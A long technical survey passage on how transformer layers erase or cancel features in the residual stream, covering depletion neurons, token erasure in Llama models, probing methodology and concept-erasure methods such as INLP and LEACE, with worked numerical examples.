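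In the blocked run, the ratio after layer 2's attention block was 0.91. It would have been about 0.12 again if the heads wrote a fixed vector. The median ratios of the individual heads also moved close to zero. Blocking only removed L0H2's output from the heads' input, so most of the opposing write must have depended on that output, about 85 percent by the study's estimate. The ratio in the blocked run fell after layer 2, which suggests that later components also cancel some of L0H2's output.

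The blocking test doesn't show that the information is gone, because the heads may have moved it to another direction, which the projection ratio wouldn't detect. To look for such a copy, one could subtract the heads' output in the blocked run from their output in the normal run. The difference contains everything they write because of L0H2, in every direction.

L0H2's output may also not have been the only copy of the information it carried. The study does not establish what the head does, but reports that it resembles heads that carry information about a token's position. The model adds a learned position vector to every token before layer 0, so if L0H2 does carry position, its output repeats information that was already in the stream. Any part of the output that is the same for every input carries no information, so cancelling it removes none.

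One can also test directly whether later layers still depend on a write. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) describes this test for a two-layer model that sorts sequences. The test subtracts the first attention block's output from the stream as soon as the first MLP block has read it, runs the rest of the model, and checks whether any predicted token in the sorted output changes. If no token changes, the later layers did not depend on the original write, possibly because the MLP block had already passed on the relevant information. A trained component could then cancel that write without harming the output.

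Methods that assume a write persists can give misleading results when a later component cancels it. Direct logit attribution estimates a component's effect by multiplying its output by the unembedding matrix, which turns the final state into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", this method indicates that L0H2 favours "bottom" over "top". But it gives the same result when the head receives unrelated text of the same length, so the head can't have computed the answer from the prompt. Four other heads with high scores were tested the same way, and their scores changed sharply.

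On 30 training samples, the part of the six heads' output that depended on L0H2 offset an average of about 61 percent of L0H2's apparent contribution, and the two had a correlation of −0.70. The earlier version also reported a correlation of only −0.16 between L0H2 and the six heads' full output, possibly because the heads perform many other functions. So even in the best-documented case, cancellation may be a small part of what the cancelling heads do. This case also covers only one cancelled head in one small model, and the study recommends testing others.

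### Neurons that write against the current token

The residual stream begins as the embedding of the current token and ends as a prediction of the next one. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) searched OPT, a family of ReLU models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, for neurons that take part in this change.

They ran the models on more than 5 million tokens of text and searched the first half of the layers for token detectors, neurons that respond to particular tokens whatever the context. A neuron had to pass three steps:

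1. Between one and five tokens account for at least 95 percent of the neuron's activations.
2. Of all tokens, the search keeps those on which the neuron is active at least 95 percent of the time.
3. The tokens kept in step 2 together account for at least 95 percent of the neuron's activations.

The count excludes the start-of-text token, which activates many neurons. The largest model has 5,351 token detectors. Most respond to variants of one word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles". Each layer mostly covers different tokens from the layers before it. In the largest model, no layer has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but all the layers together cover over 10,000.

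To find out what these neurons write, Voita and colleagues multiplied their output weights by the unembedding matrix. This gives a number for each token in the vocabulary, positive if the neuron raises that token's score and negative if it lowers it. A neuron in layer 5 that responds to "weather" raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow that word, and lowers the score of "weather" itself. A neuron in layer 10 that responds to "school" raises the scores of "girl", "boy" and "district" and lowers those of the forms of "school". More than 80 percent of token detectors write in a direction away from the tokens that activate them, compared with about half for random directions.

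Voita and colleagues conclude from this that the model explicitly removes the current token from the stream. They present the finding as evidence against an older view, that the token's identity is only buried under later writes that help to predict the next token. They argue that earlier researchers looked only at the tokens a neuron promotes and so missed the ones it suppresses.

The projection ratio of the stream to the token's original embedding can distinguish the two accounts. The ratio falls if neurons remove the embedding, but stays near 1 if later writes only make the embedding a smaller share of the whole vector. The 80 percent figure can't distinguish them because it reflects only the sign of each neuron's output, so a neuron that subtracts a thousandth of the embedding counts the same as one that subtracts all of it.

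Lowering the current token's score also helps with prediction, whether or not it clears any space. Words rarely follow themselves directly, so "weather" is a poor guess for the word after "weather". In a model that uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, as OPT does, the embedding of "weather" also raises the score of "weather" as the next token, and later writes have to counteract it. A neuron that does so lowers the score of a bad prediction and shrinks the embedding in a single write, so we can't tell from its weights which effect training favoured. In a model with separate matrices, such as gelu-4l, a neuron could lower the score without changing the embedding.

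A token detector that writes against a token's embedding also adds information about that token. Let e be the embedding of "weather", and suppose the detector writes −e + d, where d is the part that promotes "patterns" and "conditions". This removes the embedding, but d is in the stream only because the current token was a form of "weather", so a probe can learn to identify the word from d. The probe may no longer be able to distinguish "weather" from "Weather", since both activate the same neuron and receive the same d. Probes at each layer can test how readable the current token remains in real models.

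### Enrichment and depletion in gated neurons

OPT is an older design, and most current language models use gated neurons. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, w_gate and w_in, and one set of output weights, w_out. For a normalised state x, it writes

SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

where SiLU is the smooth activation function defined earlier. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, classified the neurons of 12 such models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen, by the cosine similarities between these weights. If w_in and w_out have a cosine above 0.5, the neuron tends to add more of what it reads, and they call it an enrichment neuron. If the cosine is below −0.5, the neuron tends to subtract what it reads, and they call it a depletion neuron. Either type is conditional if w_gate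 points in a different direction from w_out, because a separate feature then controls when the neuron acts.

A conditional depletion neuron can cancel both values of a binary feature, unlike the ReLU neuron described above. Let the stream contain pv, where v has length 1 and p is +1 or −1, and let w_in = v and w_out = −v. If the gate factor SiLU(w_gate · x) is g, the neuron writes −gpv and leaves (1 − g)pv. It cancels the feature completely only when g = 1. When g = 0.9, a tenth of the feature remains, and when g = 2, the feature's sign is reversed.

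In all 12 models, the median cosine between w_in and w_out was positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the final layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons wrote along a direction they read, and up to half did so in layers 7 to 11. More than 80 percent of these were conditional enrichment neurons. Depletion neurons appeared mainly in the last few layers, though some models, such as OLMo, also had a group of conditional depletion neurons in earlier layers.

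The order is different in older models. In GPT-2, neurons with opposed input and output weights are mostly in earlier layers, and OPT's token detectors are in the first half of the network. Gerstner and Schütze take this as a sign that gated models have a quite different internal structure. But they caution that Voita and colleagues selected neurons by when they are active rather than by their input weights, so the detectors in OPT may not be depletion neurons in this sense.

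A depletion neuron may add more to the stream than it removes. When w_in and w_out have a cosine of −0.5, a write of length 1 has a component of −0.5 along the input direction and 0.87 perpendicular to it. Gerstner and Schütze found that cosines close to 1 or −1 are very rare, and concluded that neurons which write along their input directions usually also add new, related information.

The weights of one neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B mark it as a depletion neuron for the word "again", but it doesn't always act as one. It is often strongly active before words like "meanwhile" and "instead", where it may prevent the model from predicting "again" by mistake. But where "again" is a plausible next word, the weighted sum w_gate · x is slightly negative, so the SiLU output is negative too. This flips the sign of the neuron's write, and the neuron adds to "again". With ReLU, the gate factor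 would be zero and the neuron would write nothing.

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that depletion neurons remove attributes that the next-token prediction does not directly need. They had not yet tested this by disabling the neurons, and they chose their case studies from neurons that seemed easy to interpret. The "again" neuron fits a simpler explanation equally well, which is that it improves the prediction by making a wrong guess less likely just before the output.

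### How much of an added direction reaches the readout

An experimenter can add a known vector to the stream and measure what reaches the end, instead of examining components one at a time. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) does this with a 12-layer model built like GPT-2 Small. Oskin added a vector w just before a chosen layer, at 10 percent of token positions and with a tenth of the stream's typical norm. Oskin then ran the model with and without the addition, took the difference Δ between the two final states, and defined survival as the cosine between Δ and w.

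Vectors added before layer 2 had a survival of 0.11. For vectors added before the last layer, survival was between 0.33 and 0.81, depending on the kind of direction. Oskin tried random directions, directions associated with particular tokens at that layer, the main directions of variation in the stream, and directions that raise one token's output score. Random directions survived best at every depth. Early additions also affected other positions more, because attention carried their effects there. For vectors added at the first layer, the change at unedited positions was 40 percent as large as at edited ones, compared with 4 percent for vectors added at the last layer.

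A survival of 0.11 can occur whether the model cancelled 89 percent of the vector w or none of it, because the difference Δ contains both what is left of w and everything the later layers did in response to it. Suppose w has length 1 and stays in the stream untouched, while the response is perpendicular to w and has length 9. The cosine between Δ and w is then 1/√(1 + 81), or 0.11. If later layers instead cut w down to 0.11 and the perpendicular response has length 1, the cosine is again 0.11. The projection ratio PR(Δ, w) distinguishes the two cases, since it is 1 in the first and 0.11 in the second.

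Oskin describes early additions as buried under what follows them. He tracked a vector added before layer 3 and found that its cosine with the change in the stream fell from 0.89 after one layer to 0.25 after nine. By then, nearly all of the change was perpendicular to the original vector, which he attributes to the model's growing response. Some of that response may also oppose w, for instance through self-repair, in which later components compensate for a disturbance. An opposing write after an artificial edit therefore doesn't prove that the model cancels its own features in the same way.

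At the end of the network, between the last two insertion points, survival fell by 0.12 for directions that raise a token's output score but improved for the other three kinds of direction. Oskin attributes this to the last layer reading and responding to anything written in the directions that determine the output. In gated models, most depletion neurons are also in the last few layers, although Oskin's model uses ordinary GELU neurons.

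The first layers may also rotate information into other directions, a third possibility besides explicit removal and burial. Oskin fitted the rotation that best maps the states at one layer onto the states at the next, and found a typical angle of 81 degrees between layers 0 and 1 but only 10 to 18 degrees in later layers. He describes the first two layers as erasing the input token from the directions that represent tokens and storing it elsewhere in the stream. A pure rotation by 81 degrees leaves a vector with only 0.16 of its length along its old direction, so the projection ratio would fall almost as far as it did for L0H2. But a rotation preserves all distances between states, and a linear probe trained after it would read the feature as well as one trained before it.

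## Measuring a feature layer by layer with probes

A component may cancel an earlier write while a copy of the feature remains elsewhere in the stream. To check for such a copy, researchers train probes on the stream just before and just after the layer where they suspect erasure. The two probes should have the same form and use the same texts, token positions and labels, so that any difference in their scores comes from the layer.

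### Frozen and fresh probes

One option is to train a probe on states from before the suspected erasure and apply it unchanged to the states after it. This frozen probe fails if the feature is gone, but also if the feature has only moved. Suppose the state is (p, q), where p is +1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, and q is an unrelated coin toss, also +1 or −1. If a layer adds (−p − q, p − q), the state becomes (−q, p). A frozen probe that reads the first coordinate is then right only half the time. A fresh probe, trained on the new states, reads the second coordinate and is always right.

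Using both probes helps to tell these cases apart:

| Frozen probe | Fresh probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | At least part of the feature is still in its old form |
| Fails | Succeeds | The feature is now in a different form |
| Fails | Fails | Probes of this class can't read the feature |
| Succeeds | Fails | The training of the fresh probe went wrong |

The last row follows because the fresh probe could have learned the frozen probe's weights. Frozen probes are least reliable in the first layers, where Oskin found by far the largest rotation.

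### Linear probes, held-out data and chance

A linear probe is a sensible first choice, but it can miss a feature completely, as in the product code. If it fails, the next step is a nonlinear probe. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares the two on small models trained on formal tasks. In one transformer, an MLP probe scored 0.969 and a linear probe 0.961, but in another the MLP probe scored 0.525 and the linear probe 0.560. A wide enough MLP can match any linear probe, so its lower score in the second transformer is probably because it is hard to train on limited data.

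A random split into training and test examples may leave near-copies in both sets. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a model will successfully merge the pieces of a split word. The study put all examples of a word in the same set, so the probe was tested only on words absent from its training data. The same precaution stops a part-of-speech probe from succeeding by memorising a list of words and their tags. A standard token-identity probe needs training examples of every token, so its test set can only hold out texts.

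A failed probe should score no better than chance, which is often higher than one divided by the number of classes. If 60 percent of the test words are nouns, always guessing "noun" is right 60 percent of the time. Position can also help predict a feature. In *Refit the Probe*, a task about permutations of three objects has six possible answers, so random guessing is right 16.7 percent of the time, but a guess based only on position is right 17.7 percent of the time. The paper's control probes, trained on shuffled labels with ten shuffles for each of three model seeds, had an average accuracy between 17.5 and 17.9 percent.

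The size of the test set limits how small a remnant the probe can detect. For a balanced yes-or-no feature, the 95 percent interval around chance is about 50 ± 3.1 percent with 1,000 independent examples and 50 ± 1 percent with 10,000. It would take about 60,000 examples to narrow the interval to ± 0.4 points, just enough to detect the 50.4 percent accuracy in the earlier noise example. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so it is safer to compute the interval by resampling whole texts. A null result should include an upper limit, such as "accuracy below 51 percent", because no finite test can establish that accuracy is exactly at chance.

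### Control tasks and untrained models

A high score before the suspected erasure can mislead too, because a powerful probe may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, the same in every context, and trained a probe to predict it. The probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. In the first layer of ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks, the results in percent were:

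| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP's extra 0.1 points on the real tags could easily come from its greater ability to memorise. Dropout is a common way to restrain a probe by randomly switching off some of its inputs during training, but it did not reliably limit memorisation.

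Layers can rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. From ELMo's first layer to its second, linear probe accuracy fell from 97.2 to 96.6 percent, but selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read in the first layer, which helps a probe predict the part of speech. A small drop in accuracy may therefore mean that the probe can rely less on word identity.

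Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task, which makes pure memorisation the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) adds that control accuracy dropped substantially when the same probes were applied to a randomly initialised model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe. If a layer makes words harder to identify, control accuracy falls and selectivity can rise even though the layer has added no information about part of speech. Researchers should report accuracy on both the real task and the control task, not just the difference.

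For token identity, this kind of control doesn't work. A probe has to identify the token to give it the right random tag, so the control task is a simplified version of the real one. Shuffling labels across individual occurrences avoids this problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a version of this for probes that predict success from a model's state. Such a probe could score well by inferring the state's position in the text and predicting the success rate there. The study therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link to individual questions. All 50 probes at the layers it focused on beat this control.

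Running the same probes on an untrained copy of the model shows how much decodability depends on training. For token identity, the untrained model may score higher than the trained one. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) cites earlier work in which untrained recurrent networks beat trained ones at predicting word identity, and notes that nothing forces an untrained network to discard information about its input. If token identity becomes less decodable with depth in a trained model but not in an untrained copy, training probably caused the decline.

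### Conditional probing

Probe scores can be equal before and after a layer even if the layer changes which information is usable. Suppose a feature has four equally likely values, encoded in two bits. If a probe can read only the first bit before the layer and only the second bit after it, the usable information is 1 bit both times. The difference is zero, although the layer has hidden one bit and added another.

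Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced, can detect this. One probe receives a baseline B and a state R side by side, and another receives B and a vector of zeros. The difference between their average errors estimates

I_V(R→Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, R)

We measure what the layer hid by setting B to the stream after the layer and R to the stream before it. Swapping B and R measures what the layer added. In the example, both quantities are 1 bit.

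Hewitt and colleagues used a model's initial word embeddings as the baseline for conditional probing. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, ordinary probes suggested that part-of-speech information decays in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the embeddings decays. The rest, such as the part of speech of an ambiguous word in context, remains accessible much deeper in the network. Conditioning on the embeddings made no difference to the results for named entities or sentiment.

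Conditional probing can also suggest a loss where none occurred. Suppose the stream holds only a large random number n before a layer, and the layer adds a small feature y to make n + y. A probe on the later state has trouble reading y, but a probe that sees both states can subtract n to recover it. The earlier state then seems to contain information that the later state lacks, although it contains nothing about y. So the experimenter should also probe the earlier state alone.

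### Token identity across the layers

The current token is a natural test case because every stream begins with it and next-token prediction may not need its exact form. Voita and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on the same data for different tasks and tracked the token through the layers. They collected states for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, grouped the states at each layer into 10,000 clusters, and estimated the mutual information between cluster and token. In the next-token language model, the estimate fell steadily with depth. In the masked language model, which predicts hidden words from the context on both sides, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers.

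A second method, which checked whether a state's nearest neighbours came from the same token, gave a very similar result. Voita and colleagues suggest that the masked model rebuilds the token's identity with information from other positions. But clusters and nearest neighbours mostly reflect the directions in which states vary most, so the identity signal could instead have remained in directions with little variation and then grown again. The clustering estimate is a lower bound on how much information the states contain, because clustering can only lose information.

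In newer language models, linear probes don't show a steady decline in information about the current token. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe for each layer of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models. Each probe maps the state to a vector and compares it with the model's input embeddings. Accuracy was high in the first layers, lowest around the middle, partly recovered later and fell again near the end. Rizwan and colleagues interpret the dip as a temporary change in how the models encode the token. Some models may have a shallow dip or none. In *Through the Bottleneck* (2026), a linear probe on the 512-dimensional residual stream of a small language model still identified the current token, out of 32,768 possible tokens, with 96.5 percent accuracy at layer 12 of 24.

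### Token erasure in Llama models

Averages over all tokens can hide a sharp loss at particular positions. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) studied multi-token words and names in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. Llama-2-7b, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which has a related meaning. Earlier research suggested that models collect information about such a word or name at its last token, so the team asked whether the state there also records the individual tokens.

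They trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict the current token, each of the three tokens before it, or the next one. For training data, they used a random sample of 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text. They then tested the probes on the subjects of factual statements, such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica", and kept only prompts the model completed correctly. This left 5,063 prompts for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b.

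Probe accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of a subject, but stayed much higher at other tokens. The same drop appeared at the last token of multi-token words and names in Wikipedia articles. But for single-token subjects, the probes still recovered the preceding token nearly 100 percent of the time. This suggests that the loss comes from combining several tokens, not just from reaching the end of a name.

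Feucht and colleagues turned this pattern into an erasure score for any sequence of n tokens from position p to position q:

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ s(t, i) δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

The sum runs over every position t in the sequence and over i = −1 and i = −2. Each δ(t, i) is the probability that the layer 1 probe gives to the correct token at position t + i, minus the probability that the layer 9 probe gives to the same token. The sign s is +1 if that token is inside the sequence and −1 if it comes before it. A high score is meant to identify sequences that the model treats as a unit.

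Suppose a two-token word loses 0.8 for its last token and 0.9 for the token before that, while the three terms for tokens outside the word are each 0.1. The score is (0.8 + 0.9 − 0.3)/5 = 0.28. Losing both tokens completely would contribute only 2/5, or 0.4. But one of the highest scores in Llama-2-7b is 0.716, for the two-token word "storm". By this formula, more than 0.3 of that must come from tokens before the word becoming easier to read between layers 1 and 9. The score therefore reflects both erasure and how the sequence differs from its surroundings.

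The score has limited success at finding words. On 500 Wikipedia articles, about 45 percent of the sequences it selected for Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or names, but it found fewer than 2 percent of all the multi-token words. For Llama-3-8b, only 5 percent of the selected sequences were words or names, though others were set phrases such as "gold medalists".

### What the drop in accuracy could mean

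Accuracy may have dropped because the probes had seen too few of the tokens that occur in names. To test this for Llama-2-7b, Feucht and colleagues checked the first and middle tokens of subjects, where unfamiliar tokens should also have lowered accuracy, and found no comparable drop. They also counted how often the test sequences appeared in the probes' training data. The median was zero for both subjects and other text, and the drop remained after they removed the few non-subject sequences that appeared often.

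These checks make rare tokens an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out a change in how the model encodes the information. Training a new probe at each layer would compensate for a rotation that affects all tokens equally. However, each probe was trained on all kinds of tokens, so if the model encodes a token differently at the end of a word or name, the probe may have learned only the more common encoding.

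A direct test would train new linear and nonlinear probes only on the last tokens of multi-token words. This would need much more data, since 428,000 tokens amount to only about 13 examples per vocabulary item for Llama-2-7b and 3 for Llama-3-8b. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* provides independent evidence from interventions that word pieces are combined mainly in early layers in every architecture it tested. But a model can combine tokens without removing the information about each one.

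Even if the last position lost all information about the earlier tokens, attention heads in later layers could still copy it from those tokens' own positions, where it remains readable. No earlier position holds the last token's identity, so its exact identity has to remain in its own state or in copies that heads have already made elsewhere.

The same group later studied heads that copy repeated text (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*). Token induction heads copy exact tokens, and concept induction heads copy the meaning of whole words. When Llama-2-7b is about to repeat "windowpane", its concept heads attend to the end of the word, while its token heads attend to the next token to be copied. To copy the last token, a token head therefore reads from the position where the probes can no longer recover that token.

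The experiment replaced the outputs of selected heads with their averages over random text. Without its strongest token heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy random tokens but could still copy lists of English words. With 32 token heads disabled, it paraphrased a sentence it had previously repeated word for word. This suggests that the exact wording of ordinary text survives in states that these heads can read. The study did not test the last tokens of multi-token words separately, so it doesn't prove that they survive past layer 9.

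Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, looked at last-token states more directly. For 80 token induction heads in Llama-2-7b, they summed the matrices that map what each head reads to what it writes. They applied this sum to the last-token states of words, then tested analogies such as coding − code + dance = dancing. For several tasks that change a word's written form, the transformed states worked better than the raw ones.

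The last token therefore still carries spelling information that the model's own heads can extract. The transformation is linear, so a suitable linear probe should be able to extract it too. This makes a change in encoding a more plausible explanation for the drop, but it doesn't settle the question, because a state can contain a word's spelling without recording how the tokenizer split it.

### Depth information before and after action training

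Comparing two versions of the same model can show whether further training made a feature harder to read. Hackett, Denis-Remillard and Cassou (2026), in *From Recovery to Drop-off*, did this with a vision-language model, Molmo2-ER, and a version with further training to control robots, MolmoAct2-LIBERO. The feature was depth, the distance from the camera to each point in an image. At each of the 36 layers, they trained a fresh nonlinear probe to reproduce the estimates of a specialised depth model. They split the data by robot episode so that nearly identical frames could not appear in both training and testing. The score is the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the target:

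| Model | Layer 0 | Layer 8 | Layer 28 | Layer 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before action training | 0.712 | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.752 |
| After action training | 0.636 | 0.566 | 0.629 | 0.506 |

Action training lowered the score at every layer and made it fall at the end of the network, where it had risen in the original model. To find out which components caused the fall, Hackett and colleagues set the outputs of either the MLP or the attention blocks to zero, three layers at a time, and trained a new probe on the final state each time. Removing the last three MLP outputs raised the final score from 0.506 to 0.584, recovering well over half of the drop since layer 28. Removing the attention outputs of the same layers raised it to only 0.537. In the original model, neither edit changed the score by more than 0.015.

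The recovered score is close to the 0.576 that the action-trained model had at layer 32, before the three edited layers. Removing those layers' MLP writes therefore appears mainly to keep the score from falling further. This suggests that the MLP blocks contribute to the drop, but we can't tell from it whether they cancel the depth information or add other content that makes it harder to read. Each score comes from a single training run, and scores at neighbouring layers of the unedited model sometimes differ by up to 0.06, so the improvement of 0.078 is not much larger than the usual variation between layers.

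A further experiment favours the interference explanation, at least in the original model. Hackett and colleagues added up all the MLP writes to a given layer and probed the sum separately. It scored about 0.80 to 0.84 through most of the network, while the full stream scored between 0.66 and 0.75. They suggest that the much larger initial image and text vectors mask the depth signal. In the action-trained model, the score for the summed MLP writes fell from about 0.68 to 0.38 over the final layers, below the full stream's score. Later layers can't read this sum on its own, so a feature that an experimenter can easily isolate may still be hard for the model to read.

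## Erasing a feature against linear and nonlinear probes

When a probe's score falls across a layer, a researcher needs to know what the same probe would score if the feature were unreadable. To find out, the researcher can deliberately erase the feature from states taken before the suspected erasure, editing them so that a stated class of probes can't predict it. New probes trained on the edited states provide reference scores, because the researcher knows which probes should fail on those states.

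Suppose a linear probe scores 91 percent before a layer and 56 percent after it, and a new linear probe scores 55 percent on the edited states. Then the layer has left almost nothing that a linear probe can detect. If an MLP probe scores 80 percent on the edited states but only 56 percent after the layer, the layer has also hidden nonlinear traces of the feature that the edit left in place. Whether the rest of the model uses the feature is a separate question, which the researcher can test by running it on the edited states.

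### Repeated projection with INLP

Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes a feature in rounds:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the feature. For a feature with two values, the probe has a single weight vector w.
2. Scale w to length 1 to get u, and replace each state x with x − (u·x)u. The new states lie in the probe's null space, the set of vectors for which w·x is zero, so the probe gives them all the same score.
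3. Train a new probe on the projected states and repeat until new probes do no better than guessing.

A small example shows why one round may not be enough. Let the feature z be +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let the stream have two coordinates. The first is x1 = z + n, where n is noise with variance 1. The second, x2, does not depend on z. It has variance 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the noise. All means are zero, so the covariance matrix of the state and its cross-covariance with the feature are

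Σ = [[2, 0.5], [0.5, 1]] and c = (1, 0)

Only the first coordinate varies with the feature, but the best linear probe also uses the second to cancel some of the noise. A least-squares probe has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹c, which points along (2, −1). Projecting out that direction leaves a cross-covariance of (0.2, 0.4), so a second probe can still predict the feature. The second round of INLP then removes the only direction left, and every state becomes zero.

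Large models have more dimensions to spare, but the damage can still be considerable. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) ran 20 rounds of INLP on BERT to erase part of speech, using 18 tags. This removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, and probes could still do better than always guessing the most common tag. Their own method, LEACE, removed only 17 dimensions.

### Linear guardedness and equal class means

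LEACE is designed to achieve linear guardedness, the condition that no linear probe predicts the feature better than a constant guess. The condition must hold for every convex loss, including the log loss used earlier to measure usable information. Belrose and colleagues prove that states satisfy it exactly when every class has the same mean state. In the example, the average state for z = +1 would have to equal the average for z = −1.

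If all classes have the same mean, no linear probe can achieve a lower convex loss than the best constant guess. A linear probe's average score for a class is its score at the class mean, so equal means give every class the same average score. For a convex loss, the probe's average loss over a class is at least the loss at that average score, which a probe that always outputs that score would achieve.

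Equal class means are also necessary. A linear probe with zero weights can do no better than the best constant guess. If the mean of some class differs from the overall mean, the log loss at that guess has a nonzero slope with respect to the weights, so a small change to them in the right direction lowers the loss.

It is easier to work with covariances than with class means. Let Z_j be 1 for examples of class j and 0 for all others. Then

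Cov(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z = j) · (E[X_i | Z = j] − E[X_i])

The covariance is zero exactly when class j has the same mean as the whole population in coordinate i. So a state linearly guards a feature if and only if its cross-covariance with the labels is zero. For a continuous feature such as depth, zero cross-covariance guarantees only that no linear regression has lower squared error than the best constant prediction.

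Yes-or-no accuracy is not a convex loss, so the guarantee does not cover it. In the product code, both classes have a mean of zero, yet a linear rule classified three of the four states correctly. Researchers who use linear erasure as a reference should therefore report log loss as well as accuracy.

### Erasing with the smallest change

An edit of the form r(x) = Ax + b changes the cross-covariance from Σ_XZ to AΣ_XZ. It achieves linear guardedness if A maps every column of Σ_XZ to zero. Many matrices do this, including the zero matrix, which deletes everything. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, uses the edit with the smallest mean squared change, E‖r(x) − x‖²:

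r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean state, and W whitens the states, making their coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1. P is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ_XZ, the whitened directions that covary with the feature, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. LEACE therefore centres and whitens the state, isolates the part that covaries with the feature, converts that part back to the original coordinates, and subtracts it from the original state.

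For a feature with two values, the cross-covariance is a single vector c. If Σ has an inverse, the formula becomes

r(x) = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

The fraction is the output of the best linear probe, up to scale. LEACE measures the state along the probe's direction, Σ⁻¹c, but subtracts along c, the direction in which the class means differ. INLP uses one direction for both, so its first round left some covariance behind.

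In the example, the fraction is x1 − 0.5·x2, so LEACE maps (x1, x2) to (0.5·x2, x2). Neither new coordinate covaries with the feature because x2 does not. The mean squared change is

E(x1 − 0.5·x2)² = 2 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75

Deleting the first coordinate changes the representation by 2 in mean squared distance, and the two rounds of INLP change it by 3. An affine edit that erases the feature must change it by at least 1.75. Such an edit has to map (1, 0) to zero, so its output can depend only on x2. It can leave x2 unchanged, and replacing x1 with a·x2 gives a change of 2 − a + a², which is smallest at a = 0.5. LEACE replaces the first coordinate with its best estimate from information unrelated to the feature.

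A new probe could learn as much from (0, x2) as from (0.5·x2, x2). But the difference affects the model's later layers, because their weights are fixed and fit the usual relation between the two coordinates.

Many researchers erase a feature more simply, by projecting out the difference between the class means. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues prove in *MidSteer* (2026) that this projection is the same as LEACE when the states have zero mean, uncorrelated coordinates and unit variances. For other centred states, the projection still equalises the class means but may change the states more than necessary. In the example, it deletes the first coordinate.

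Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT's final-layer states for short biographies. Afterward, linear probes predicted the person's gender no better than chance, while accuracy in predicting profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent.

### Nonlinear traces and new data

LEACE leaves the product code unchanged because the two states in each class average to zero, which makes the class means equal. A probe that multiplies the coordinates can still read the feature.

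Large models also carry much that LEACE misses. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, applied it to face images from CelebA, a collection with labelled attributes such as smiling. They used the vectors that four image models computed for these faces, and ran the test for 85 pairs of attributes, erasing one attribute in each pair. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, for which chance is 0.5:

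| Probe after LEACE | Test images | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Those used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear | New | 0.538–0.554 |
| MLP | New | 0.863–0.903 |

The first row holds by construction, so it provides no evidence that the erasure works elsewhere. On new images, a linear probe does slightly better than chance because LEACE estimates the class means from a finite sample. He and colleagues show that, for a strong feature, the squared size of the remaining mean difference in whitened coordinates scales with d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of fitting examples. A stream with 4,096 dimensions therefore needs more than five times as many examples as one with 768 to achieve the same precision.

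### Leaks within subgroups

A feature can be linearly unreadable in the whole population and easy to read within each part of it. Let w be a second feature, also +1 or −1, that agrees with z 80 percent of the time, and let the state be (w, z). The cross-covariance with z is (0.6, 1), and LEACE maps the state to (w − 0.6z, 0). The first coordinate then has four possible values:

| w | z | w − 0.6z |
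|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.4 |
| +1 | −1 | 1.6 |
| −1 | +1 | −1.6 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.4 |

The average is zero for both values of z, so the state is linearly guarded. But among the states with w = +1, a threshold at 1 identifies z every time. A linear probe that also receives w can recover z exactly in all four cases. A later layer might do the same if attention brings in w from another token position.

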